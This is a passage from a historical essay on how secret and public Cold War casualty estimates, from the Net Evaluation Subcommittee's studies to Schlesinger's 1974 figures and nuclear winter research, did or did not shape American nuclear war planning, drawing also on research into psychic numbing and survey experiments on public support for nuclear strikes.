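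For 1963 the NESC had instructions to emphasize the damage to the United States. Its staff played out a nuclear war for each year from 1964 to 1968, once with a Soviet first strike and once with an American one. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), the text of the presentation for Kennedy, gives the results. The staff also tested an American first strike in 1968, assuming the United States had more missiles, better air defenses, missile defenses around 23 cities, and a national shelter program.

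| War | Soviet weapons that reached the United States | Total yield | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet first strike, 1964 | 409 | 2,584 megatons | 93 million |
| American first strike, 1964 | 108 | 662 megatons | 63 million |
| American first strike, 1968, with stronger forces and defenses | 106 | 950 megatons | 51 million |

Striking first in 1964 would cut the number and total yield of Soviet weapons reaching the United States by about three-quarters, but it would cut American deaths by only a third. The staff assumed that the Soviet Union would aim its surviving weapons at cities, so its retaliation would kill about 95,000 Americans per megaton, compared with about 36,000 in a Soviet first strike. Waiting would make things worse, because a Soviet first strike in 1968 would kill 134 million Americans.

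The conclusion depended heavily on that assumption about cities. Kaysen and McNamara had hoped that Soviet leaders would spare American cities if the United States spared theirs. The NESC's staff thought this would be "illogical" for the Soviet Union, whose force was small and easy to destroy on the ground. That judgment was reasonable, but a study that assumed it couldn't show whether a limited war would stay limited. The staff also expected the Soviet Union to begin deploying 100-megaton weapons in 1965, which raised the estimates for later years.

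Bundy sent Kennedy the main conclusions before the meeting on 12 September, along with questions to ask. After hearing that the United States would suffer severe losses even if it attacked first, Kennedy said that the two countries had reached a stalemate. General Leon Johnson, the NESC's director, concluded that nuclear war was "impossible if rational men control governments". Rusk was less sure. He argued that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other "beyond its tolerance level". On this view, an estimate that made leaders less willing to start a nuclear war could also make them bolder in a crisis, which could lead to nuclear war anyway.

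This is the best evidence that a casualty estimate affected an American president's view of using nuclear weapons. The record includes the date, the estimate and Kennedy's reaction, which follows from the estimate. Kennedy had known since 1961 that a Soviet attack could kill tens of millions of Americans. In 1963 he learned that they would die even if the United States attacked first. He could not have learned this from a general horror of nuclear war, because a first strike might have seemed the best way to prevent those deaths.

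The evidence is limited because Kennedy was killed ten weeks later and no crisis tested his conclusion. Other officials kept using the argument. In a later discussion, recorded in the State Department's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council*, McNamara said that a nuclear war would kill 50 to 100 million people on each side and that this would deter any rational leader.

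### Brezhnev and the button

In 1972, according to one account, the Soviet General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders the expected results of an American first strike. The strike was expected to kill 80 million Soviet citizens and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. As part of the exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button that launched three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defense minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

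The story comes from Andrian Danilevich, a general who had worked on strategy for the General Staff. He told it in the early 1990s to John Hines and colleagues, who were interviewing former Soviet officers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a study for the Pentagon. Danilevich was well placed to know about the exercise, but he was describing it about 20 years later, and such a vivid scene could easily have become more dramatic with retelling. The account needs confirmation from a Soviet record made at the time.

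Even if every detail is right, the story doesn't show that the estimate alone frightened Brezhnev. He had also just been asked to launch missiles, and he seems to have worried that they were real. His fear is good evidence that he didn't want a nuclear war, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building more missiles through the 1970s.

### Retaliation or a taboo?

Leaders had reasons not to use nuclear weapons even without a casualty estimate. They feared retaliation, and many of them may have believed that using nuclear weapons first was wrong or would make their country an outcast. Scholars call this second restraint the nuclear taboo. In a confrontation with the Soviet Union, the taboo is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, because both would lead to the same decision.

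Vietnam is a better test because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, argues that the taboo against using nuclear weapons helps explain why the United States accepted defeat without using them. The United States had suitable targets, including ports, bridges and airfields, and enough small nuclear weapons to hit them. Bundy later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response played very little part in US restraint.

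Estimates of the immediate deaths can't explain the decision either. Bundy thought nuclear strikes on such targets could quite possibly have killed fewer people than the war, which killed an estimated 3.6 million Vietnamese and 58,000 Americans. If officials had compared only the immediate death tolls, nuclear strikes might have looked better. They rejected them, which suggests they cared about which weapon they used as well as how many people it killed.

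The main rival explanation is fear of escalation. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned in October 1964 that a wider war would create pressure to use nuclear weapons against China, and that the Soviet Union "could not sit by" if that happened. Rusk had warned of a similar danger in June. Tannenwald accepts that this fear mattered, but points out that officials disagreed about it throughout the war. The Joint Chiefs thought the risk was low, and even Rusk was willing to risk a major escalation.

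Her reply weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out. A president could think that a war with the Soviet Union was unlikely and still refuse to risk it, because it might kill 100 million Americans. So the secret estimates may have mattered even though nobody was proposing an all-out attack. Rusk had attended the briefings of 1961 and 1963, so he knew roughly what the worst outcome would be. But it is an inference that he had the estimates in mind, and the deliberations Tannenwald describes were mostly about Chinese intervention, political costs and military usefulness.

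Some of Kennedy's reluctance also came before his first NESC briefing. In the spring of 1961 he decided against sending troops to fight in Laos. By Tannenwald's account, he did so once he realized that they would be outnumbered and that his military chiefs were counting on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. The July estimate can't have caused that decision, and at most it strengthened a reluctance he already had.

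Eisenhower's advice to President Johnson in February 1965 is direct evidence that leaders recognized something like a taboo on using nuclear weapons. He advised Johnson to use them if China entered the war in Vietnam and could not be stopped without them. He suggested strikes from aircraft carriers on large troop formations and supply depots, and said the United States should not be bound by the "gentleman's agreement" against nuclear use in Korea. He would have had no reason to mention the agreement if the only restraint had been military. His advice is evidence about the people who could order a strike, whereas later survey experiments tested the taboo among the public.

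### Whose deaths mattered?

The government created the NESC to count American losses. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 263d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) describes its original task as evaluating the Soviet Union's ability to "inflict direct injury" on the United States and its overseas bases. The NESC received instructions to examine the results of an American attack in detail only in 1956. By contrast, Kaysen noted that the war planners' estimates for SIOP-62 customarily left out American casualties, although officials expected at least 16 million.

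The 1963 study projected about 140 million Soviet deaths whichever side began the war, because American planners sought the same level of destruction in Soviet cities in both cases. Only the American toll could therefore have affected the choice between striking first and waiting, and Kennedy's conclusion that preemption offered no advantage depended on it. McNamara had used the same kind of argument in rejecting a first-strike force, and the estimate that reportedly frightened Brezhnev was also of deaths in his own country.

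Officials cared about foreign deaths, as Shoup's objection over China showed, but they responded by asking for a different plan. When officials argued against starting a nuclear war at all, they usually cited deaths on their own side or on both sides.

Leaders would have feared Soviet weapons without any estimate. But the NESC estimated how many of those weapons would survive an American attack and what damage they would do, which gave leaders a specific reason not to strike first.

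Eisenhower's advice in 1965 shows how much that reason depended on the enemy. More than six years after the NESC's 1958 briefing, he was still prepared to use nuclear weapons against Chinese troops. China had tested its first bomb only four months earlier, and he did not think using the weapons would make a wider war more likely.

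## Why did the planning go on when the figures were known?

By 1963 two presidents had heard, year after year, that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of Americans and even more people in the Soviet Union and its allies, yet the United States went on preparing for one. Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him, and some officers objected to it, so indifference doesn't explain their behavior well. Historians, psychologists and former officials have suggested other explanations, several of which could be true at once.

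### Planners had targets to destroy and no limit on deaths

The staff in Omaha planned to meet goals for damage to targets, and nobody gave it a maximum number of deaths. A planner who met his goals had done his job whether the attack killed 100 million people or 200 million. In the NESC's 1957 study, SAC retaliated with 720 bombers and 47 missiles against military targets in the Soviet Union, including 74 government control centers. The National Security Archive notes that SAC did not target industry or population as such. People in the study were killed by fallout and by weapons that missed their targets or hit military targets inside cities. The study counted the blast and heat from those weapons as a "bonus".

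The people who estimated the deaths had no authority over the plan either. In 1957 the NESC's analysts recommended better air defenses, missile defenses, fallout shelters, warning systems, protected missile sites and dispersed forces on constant alert, and later reports repeated the advice. These measures would have protected Americans or American weapons, but they would not have reduced the number of people an American attack killed.

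In November 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, the NESC's staff examined whether the United States could fight a nuclear war in a "discriminating manner", end it on acceptable terms and avoid "unnecessary damage" to enemies and allies. According to the National Security Archive, this was the government's first systematic study of how to end a nuclear war. Smith, by then an assistant to Taylor at the Joint Chiefs, read a late draft and warned that some readers might think it "makes the unreal seem possible".

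Eden's account of why planners ignored fire also depends on what an organization treats as its job. But a division of work explains the planners' behavior better than it explains the behavior of the presidents, who had authority over everyone involved. Eisenhower heard the NESC's estimate in 1958 and approved the targeting policy in 1960, so he could have used the estimate to set a limit in the policy. Deaths were not entirely outside the planners' goals either, because the study that set the level of urban destruction had counted Soviet casualties among its results.

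### The deaths were part of the threat

Less than two weeks after Eisenhower heard the 1958 estimate of 196 million deaths, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Gunderson of the Air Force briefed the NESC on how his service expected to fight. He said that the United States needed a force that could do "decisive damage" to all the Soviet Union's means of delivering nuclear weapons, and that it also had to convince its enemies of "our determination to employ this force". An officer who agreed would have seen a smaller attack as weaker protection for Americans.

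Gunderson was talking about destroying weapons, but McNamara's later standard of assured destruction made deaths an explicit part of the threat. According to Trachtenberg (2022), in *Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, the figures McNamara used over the years required the United States to be able to kill 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 to 75 percent of its industry, which he thought would take the equivalent of 400 megatons. By this standard, a higher estimate of Soviet deaths indicated success until it reached the required level, and anything beyond that was overkill.

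The planners' best defense is that the war they planned for never happened. If fear of the American attack prevented it, the plan saved the people it would have killed, and a milder plan might have been more dangerous. Trachtenberg, a Pentagon official from 2017 to 2019, writes that during the Cold War, trying to prevent war by making it as destructive as possible was seen as the morally superior position. Neither critics nor defenders can prove whether the threat had to be so large, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with a smaller arsenal.

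McNamara's figures suggest that deterrence didn't require attacks as large as those planned. By the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimate, the alert force alone would have killed a larger share of the Soviet population than his standard required, and the full force would have killed many more people. In the NESC's hypothetical 1958 war, the United States aimed 100 megatons at Moscow, a quarter of what McNamara later considered enough for the whole Soviet Union.

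Planners could reply that they needed a margin because a Soviet attack would destroy many American weapons before they could be launched. That is a good reason to own more weapons than the standard required, but it hardly justifies launching all of them in a preemptive attack, when few would have been lost.

Deterrence also doesn't explain why officials kept the estimates secret. American officials could use the estimates to judge whether the threat was big enough, but a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Soviet leaders could see American bombers and nuclear tests, but they could not read the NESC's reports. A president could therefore have changed the plan so that it was expected to kill millions fewer people without the Soviet Union noticing, as long as the forces looked the same.

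Trachtenberg rejects the idea that the United States still relies on threatening cities. He quotes official policy from Nixon's 1974 directive to the Biden administration's 2022 review, which said that the United States would not intentionally target civilians in violation of the law of war. These statements are good evidence of what presidents wanted but weaker evidence of what the plans contained, because commanders did not always follow presidents' instructions closely.

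### Reports asked who came out ahead

The NESC's task was to find the "net" result of a war, so its staff compared the two sides' losses. In its 1958 report, the NESC predicted that 50 million Americans would die, but concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". It also called the country's survival as a nation "highly probable", according to the Center for Public Integrity.

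The 1959 report described a war in 1962 in which American forces had been on high alert for two days before the Soviet attack. Within a year 60 million Americans were dead, more than half of them from radiation. The American counterattack killed 96 million people in the Soviet Union. The United States would need years to recover fully, but the report noted that the Soviet Union would suffer more deaths and more industrial damage.

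If the winner is the side that loses less, every additional Soviet death improves the American result, so no estimate of Soviet deaths, however high, can count against the plan. Wellerstein told the Center for Public Integrity that officials used this kind of analysis to justify a massive arsenal, because more American weapons could always improve the comparison.

The comparisons also rested on an overestimate of Soviet forces. The 1958 report assumed that Soviet missiles would deliver 234 warheads to the United States in 1961, but experts now think the Soviet Union had only ten such missiles that year. The error raised the expected number of American deaths and gave anyone who believed the estimate another reason to ask for more weapons.

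Yet officials often didn't judge a war by comparing the two sides' losses. McNamara had argued against a first-strike force by citing American deaths alone. In 1963 the NESC itself stopped finding an American advantage. If favorable comparisons had been the main reason the plan survived, it should have changed after that, but the basic options of SIOP-63 stayed in place for more than another decade.

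### Few people saw the figures

Officials kept the estimates even from people whose work depended on them. The 1959 study that led to SIOP-62 examined what kind of nuclear war to plan. It was so secret that only the NESC's staff director, Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, and his staff worked on it. The NESC's regular members did not take part, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of civil defense, who was responsible for protecting civilians in a nuclear war.

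Members of Congress, scientists and voters could hardly object to the estimates, because they had never seen them. The public knew almost nothing about the NESC. Burr told the Center for Public Integrity that officials were "really afraid of information about this getting out to the public". The group's name appeared in the press once, in 1956, when its deputy director died in a plane crash in the Potomac River, but the news stories didn't explain what the group did. Historians learned about it only in the 1980s and 1990s.

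The casualty figures were secret, but the people with the most power over the plan saw them. Kistiakowsky, Burke, Shoup and Kaysen all had access, and all objected. More readers would have meant more objections, but the early objections changed little.

Secrecy within the government probably did more to protect the plan than secrecy from the public. A president who knew the death toll but not the target list could ask for a less destructive attack but could not tell whether he had received one. Carter was in this position in 1980.

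### McNamara and the end of the NESC

The government also abolished the group that produced the estimates. After its last annual report, in 1963, the NESC turned to crisis management. In 1964 its staff studied a military crisis in Western Europe. James Goodby and other staff members interviewed American commanders there. General William Quinn, commander of the Seventh Army, doubted that the allied forces in West Germany were in the right places to stop a Soviet attack.

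The National Security Archive's account of what followed draws on Goodby's recollections. The report raised problems Pentagon planners were not considering, such as badly placed forces on the North German plain. It implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara was saying, and would probably cost the allies more. Goodby remembered that McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the NESC. He guessed that McNamara saw the NESC as a threat to his authority, because the military could use it to send its own analysis to the White House.

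McNamara gave a different reason in a memorandum to President Johnson dated 23 December 1964. He wrote that the annual studies had "value and relevance in 1958" but that their contribution was now "marginal". Pentagon offices such as the Joint Chiefs' Special Studies Group were doing the same work better. Johnson agreed, and the NESC was gone by early 1965.

Goodby described the briefing almost 50 years later, and he was guessing at McNamara's motive. The timing supports his guess, if he remembered it correctly. But the official reason may also have been true. Presidents had received much the same information in the annual reports for years, and McNamara's staff doubted the NESC's work well before 1964. In March 1961 McNamara had asked Hickey to study how many missiles and bombers the country needed. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, reviewed the final version that December and called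 its requirements "exaggerated".

Whichever motive mattered more, the episode is weak evidence that officials suppressed casualty estimates. The report that angered McNamara was about conventional defense in Europe, not the number of dead. The abolition also came too late to explain SIOP-62 or SIOP-63, and it did not end the estimates, since Nixon's staff had new ones in 1969. It mainly moved the estimating from the White House to the Pentagon. The department that built the forces and wrote the plans then also estimated their effects, so a president had less chance of hearing an independent view.

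### Do large numbers numb people?

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has done much of the research on "psychic numbing", the finding that people's concern for victims does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. If officials were numb in this way, 200 million deaths might have felt little worse to them than 100 million.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports three studies. In one comparison, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. In the third study, participants said a medical treatment would have to save many more lives to deserve the same funding when the disease threatened more people.

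Later researchers have had trouble reproducing part of this. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, records the overall outcome as mixed. Three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect.

Even the original finding does not explain the war planners' behavior well. If people respond to proportions, the Joint Chiefs' statement that an attack would cause casualties among 54 percent of the Soviet population should have had a powerful effect.

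A stronger version of the idea is that concern shrinks as the number of victims grows. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) reported four studies suggesting that compassion may begin to decline with the second person in danger. They could reverse the decline by describing several people as a single unit. But *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, an experiment with nearly 1,200 participants, failed to reproduce an earlier finding that compassion collapses when there are more children to help.

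In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) looked for the effect by scanning the brains of 25 people, nearly all British, as they read 200 short headlines about real groups in danger, from one person to tens of thousands. Brain responses weakened as the numbers rose when the people in danger were British, and were strongest for groups of moderate size when they were foreign. But responses to possible losses of money grew with the amount at stake.

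The same participants also imagined being government ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. On average, they allocated £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but only £7.04 per person to save more than 10,000. The spending limit made most of this drop unavoidable, because nobody could have spent more than about £9 per person to save 10,812 people. Most of the drop therefore can't be attributed to numbing.

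The smaller groups are a fairer test because few participants reached the limit. The amount per person fell to £2,972 for five people and £721 for 32, or about £14,900 and £23,100 in total. So participants spent more to save more people, but not nearly in proportion. This supports the milder version of numbing, in which each additional life counts for less, though the sample was only 25 young volunteers.

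### Would Americans approve of a nuclear strike?

Surveys about nuclear weapons come closer to the decision a president might face. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that resembled the war with Japan in 1945. The United States could continue a ground war and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

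The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan, speaking at Harvard's Kennedy School, said 60 percent of respondents supported the strike that would kill 100,000. Raising the deaths to 2 million made little difference, and Stanford News (2017) reported that a clear majority would still approve. An even larger share approved of killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs. Respondents seem to have cared more about saving American soldiers than about the type of weapon or the number of Iranians it killed.

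Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave the same scenario to 2,957 American adults in an online survey in the fall of 2024. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die as well as the number of Iranian civilians. The table shows the percentage of respondents who preferred a nuclear strike to continuing the ground war.

| American soldiers expected to die in the ground war | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | Strike kills 2 million civilians |
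|---|---|---|
| Number not mentioned | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

When few American lives were at risk in the ground war, respondents were about equally willing to kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million, which is consistent with numbing. But once 8,000 or more soldiers were at risk, fewer respondents were willing to kill 2 million than 100,000, and at 40,000 soldiers the difference was 14 percentage points. Several respondents said they had compared the two death tolls. One thought saving 40,000 Americans justified killing 100,000 foreigners but not 2 million.

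Support was also lower than in the 2017 study, where more than half preferred the strike with only 20,000 soldiers at risk. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that Americans have changed their minds. Slovic's group recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from a pool of paid volunteers.

Some people who ignored the civilian toll were not numb to it. Slovic and colleagues also asked respondents about punishment, including whether they supported the death penalty and whether they agreed that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive respondents were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to support a strike. After seeing both strikes side by side, 45 people switched from the one that would kill 100,000 to the one that would kill 2 million, so they had evidently noticed the difference and preferred the higher toll.

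The comparison also increased support for using a nuclear weapon, which matters more for war planning. Among respondents who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers then offered them the smaller strike as well, support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. In this group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. "It's kind of like a bargain," one person wrote.

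Kaysen had shown Kennedy's staff a similar comparison in 1961, between SIOP-62 and a raid that might kill fewer than a million people. The experiment supports the fear that limited options make nuclear war easier to start, a fear Trachtenberg dismisses as illogical. But seeing both strikes led 59 people across the whole study to give up on bombing altogether.

Other researchers have reduced support for a strike by changing what people read. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the rules against attacking civilians, and fewer approved of bombing the Iranian city. In another, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast's aftermath made people less willing to use the bomb. If that result holds, a casualty total alone may move people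 less than a description of the aftermath.

Sagan and Valentino's later work is less encouraging about moral appeals. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which they showed people arguments for a strike alongside arguments against it. As in the secret record, danger to one's own side was the more persuasive argument. Moral and legal objections had much smaller effects than a warning that other countries might follow the example and use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

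### Do officials think the same way?

Officials are much closer than citizens to the decision to order a nuclear strike, and they usually know more about the consequences. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the declassified records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior American civilians and officers acted out international crises and then discussed their choices. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

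Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists the reasons Pauly found. Players mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in 12 games, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness in nine, and damage to the country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. In one game, the designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the players still didn't see how using them would deter another attack.

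Ludvik thought that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications were debatable and that some games may never have given players a good reason to use nuclear weapons. He also noted that players knew nobody would really die. But he considered it a solid finding that these officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that officials would have answered the Iran survey as the public did.

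The games don't show whether officials were numb. Numbing would explain the scarcity of ethical arguments, but people who feel moral reluctance may give a practical reason for it, especially in front of colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of war games at RAND in the 1950s, finds that the analysts were far from cavalier about nuclear war. Many had fled or lived through the Second World War.

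Large casualty figures can also affect a president. On 8 August 1945, news reports said as many as 200,000 of Hiroshima's 340,000 residents might be dead or injured. Such figures seem to have sobered Truman, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020). But he was learning about people his own order had already killed, while Cold War officials were reading about a war that might never happen.

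Public opinion could still influence officials who don't share it. Smetana and colleagues tested this with 103 members of the British Parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants imagined advising their leader after Iran had killed 4,700 of their country's troops in an attack that included nerve gas. Some read that 81 percent of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

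When the public was in favor, the share of American employees likely to advise a nuclear strike rose from 34 to 57 percent. It rose from 26 to 42 percent among British employees and from 19 to 35 percent among members of Parliament, though the last result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public support had a clear effect only on the British employees.

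So surveys of citizens provide some evidence about the pressure on officials, even if they provide little evidence about how officials themselves think. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to restrain a president considering a nuclear strike, and these results suggest that it could even encourage one. But the experiment didn't test numbing, because it gave participants no number of Iranian deaths. They knew how many of their own troops had died, but the description of the nuclear option mentioned only "significant collateral damage".

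### Which explanations fit the record?

If relative scoring or control of the estimates had been the main reason the plans survived, a change in it should have changed the plans. But they stayed much the same after the NESC stopped predicting an American advantage in 1963, and after the NESC was abolished. Both factors may have made the figures easier to accept, but the planning didn't depend on either.

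Numbing doesn't fully explain the planning either, because Eisenhower, Kennedy and Nixon all reacted to what they heard, yet each left office with huge attack options still in force. Numbing may help explain why officials so often complained about wasted weapons rather than additional deaths. But waste was also the argument more likely to persuade a general, so we can't tell from the complaints how the officials felt.

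The division of work fits the evidence better. Presidents asked for smaller or less deadly options for more than a decade, and began to get them only after civilians at the Pentagon had gained some control over targeting. Other causes may have contributed, but this is the only case in which a change in who did the work came before a change in the attack options.

Presidents kept a plan to kill tens of millions of people because they believed the threat prevented a war. Damage goals explain better than deterrence why the planned attacks went so far beyond McNamara's standard. Planners assigned enough weapons to meet a damage goal at every target, and no president is known to have given them a limit on deaths.

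## Did published estimates do more than secret ones?

Outsiders saw or challenged a few Cold War casualty estimates. Scientists independently measured the fallout from weapons tests, senators challenged a Pentagon estimate in 1974, and climate researchers predicted a global cooling that war planners had never considered. If secrecy was the main reason the estimates didn't change policy, policy should have changed most in these cases.

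### Fallout and the test ban

Nuclear tests were already exposing people to radiation in the 1950s. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Daugherty and colleagues, one group of islanders received 175 rads, half the dose that the researchers assumed would kill half the people exposed to it.

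Most people received far less, and scientists disagreed about whether such small doses did any harm. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the danger was slight compared with the ordinary risks of life. The chemist Linus Pauling thought that any additional radiation would cause some cancers and birth defects. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That same year Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an estimate that each megaton exploded would cause about 10,000 deaths, spread over thousands of years.

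Pauling and Sakharov got large totals from tiny individual risks by assuming that harm is proportional to dose. Daugherty and colleagues made the same assumption for cancer, estimating 170,000 to 500,000 deaths for every billion person-rads. At that rate, if a billion people each received one rad, up to 500,000 of them would die, though each person's risk would be at most 1 in 2,000.

Soviet leaders used Sakharov's estimate when it suited them. It appeared a few months after they announced a halt to their own tests, and it supported their demand that the West stop too. They resumed testing in September 1961 over his objections, and the next month they exploded a 50-megaton bomb that, by his reckoning, would eventually kill several hundred thousand people.

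In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In a televised address on 26 July, Kennedy had named four benefits of the treaty: relief from fallout, lower tension, fewer nuclear-armed countries and a slower arms race. He conceded that the number of children with cancer from fallout might seem statistically small, but said that "it is not a statistical issue". He had heard secret estimates that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of Americans, yet he gave the much smaller toll from testing a prominent place in his public case for the treaty.

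The fallout estimates don't explain the treaty's timing very well. They had been public for at least five years, and the Cuban missile crisis had just given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. The governments that signed the treaty also gave up little, because they could go on testing underground. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before. Public concern about fallout helped stop the contamination of the atmosphere but not the development of new weapons.

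Governments mostly stopped underground tests too in the 1990s. Fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 took place in the last three decades, according to América TeVé's *ONU destaca negativa de potencias nucleares a ratificar prohibición de ensayos*. But late in 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

### Schlesinger's low figures

In early 1974, just after Nixon signed his directive on limited nuclear options, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had to defend the idea to Congress. He argued that the United States needed a way to respond to a Soviet attack on military targets that caused "relatively few civilian casualties". On 4 March a Senate subcommittee asked him how many he meant. "I am talking here about casualties of 15,000, 20,000, 25,000," he replied. According to Daugherty and colleagues, he never explained where the numbers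 came from.

The senators called him back on 11 September, and this time he brought calculations. He said that an attack on American missile silos would kill on the order of a million people, and an attack on bomber bases about half a million or fewer. He contrasted these figures with the 95 to 100 million he expected to die in an all-out attack.

The subcommittee's parent, the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for an outside review. A panel assembled by the office and led by Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT, questioned the Pentagon's assumptions about the attack. *The Short-term Consequences of Nuclear War for Civilians* (Duffield and von Hippel, 1984) describes what the Pentagon changed for missile silos.

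| Assumption | September 1974 | July 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on each silo | One of 1 megaton | Two of 550 kilotons |
| Height of explosion | In the air | One in the air, one at the surface |
| Wind | Typical August | Typical March, the worst case |
| Shelter | Everyone in the best available shelter for about two weeks | About 45 percent of people outside below-ground shelters |
| Deaths | About 800,000 | Up to about 5 million |

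The height of the explosion mattered because surface bursts produce the most fallout, and an attacker has to explode a warhead near the ground to be confident of destroying a missile in a hardened silo. The Pentagon's original attack would have killed fewer Americans because it would have been worse at destroying missiles. The Wiesner panel observed that the attacks were "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of the American force.

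The estimate for bomber bases had a similar flaw. Duffield and von Hippel worked backward from the Pentagon's figure of 300,000 deaths at 46 bases and inferred that the Pentagon had assumed the warheads would explode about 5 kilometers up. Explosions at 3 kilometers would have destroyed aircraft over a wider area and killed about a million people. The 5-kilometer height also fits the Pentagon's own statement about how far from each base aircraft would be destroyed.

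On 11 July 1975 the Pentagon gave a new estimate of 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths from a broad attack on missile, bomber and submarine bases. The low end was 128 times Schlesinger's highest figure from March 1974, though he may have had a much smaller attack in mind. The Pentagon also calculated that 3-megaton warheads could kill as many as 18 million people in an attack on the silos alone, though Soviet missiles with multiple warheads normally carried smaller ones.

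Outsiders had forced a correction in 16 months. Admirals Burke and Felt had complained in secret in 1960 that planners were leaving out fire, but planners were still doing so more than 30 years later. Wiesner's panel had an advantage over the admirals because it reported to senators whom Schlesinger needed to persuade.

The correction doesn't seem to have changed policy. SIOP-5, the war plan that followed from Nixon's directive, still took effect in early 1976, after the revised estimate. Daugherty and colleagues wrote that no other congressional committee pursued the subject in the next ten years. The government went on to develop the MX, a missile intended partly to threaten Soviet silos.

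A higher death toll weakened Schlesinger's argument but did not refute it. A president would hardly see an attack that killed 16 million Americans as limited, so he would be less likely to settle for a limited response. But Nixon's practical case for having a smaller option still held. The hearings also concentrated on how many Americans a Soviet attack would kill, although the number of Soviet citizens the new American options would kill was just as relevant to whether a president should have them.

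The dispute did change what officials could plausibly claim. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed the government's studies in a report that Atomic Archive reproduces. The office put immediate deaths from an attack on either country's nuclear forces at between 1 million and 20 million, and concluded that more than a million people would die "even in the best imaginable case". It thought the uncertainty might matter more than the supposedly limited nature of the attack.

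West Germans had even less official information than Americans. Duffield and von Hippel knew of no official estimate of civilian deaths from the use of medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe, so they relied on an independent one from 1982, which put the deaths from an attack on 171 missile sites, air bases and weapons depots in the two Germanies at 1.5 to 11 million. They also cited Paul Bracken, an analyst who had examined American war games in which battlefield nuclear weapons killed only thousands of civilians. The programmers had assumed that no refugees would be on the roads and that Soviet troops would drive straight into unpopulated areas. Bracken wrote that only "a collection of Fortran statements" (lines of computer code) kept the armies away from German towns.

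### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan worked out the consequences in a paper in *Science* in December 1983. They predicted that burning cities would send sooty smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and that the smoke would spread and block sunlight. Average temperatures over large parts of the earth could fall dramatically for months, according to a summary of the result by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024).

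Government scientists reached a similar conclusion in the same year but didn't publish it. In an internal study, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, estimated that a full-scale war between the superpowers could reduce the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to Portside (2024). The work outside government may have prompted the study, so the two weren't necessarily independent.

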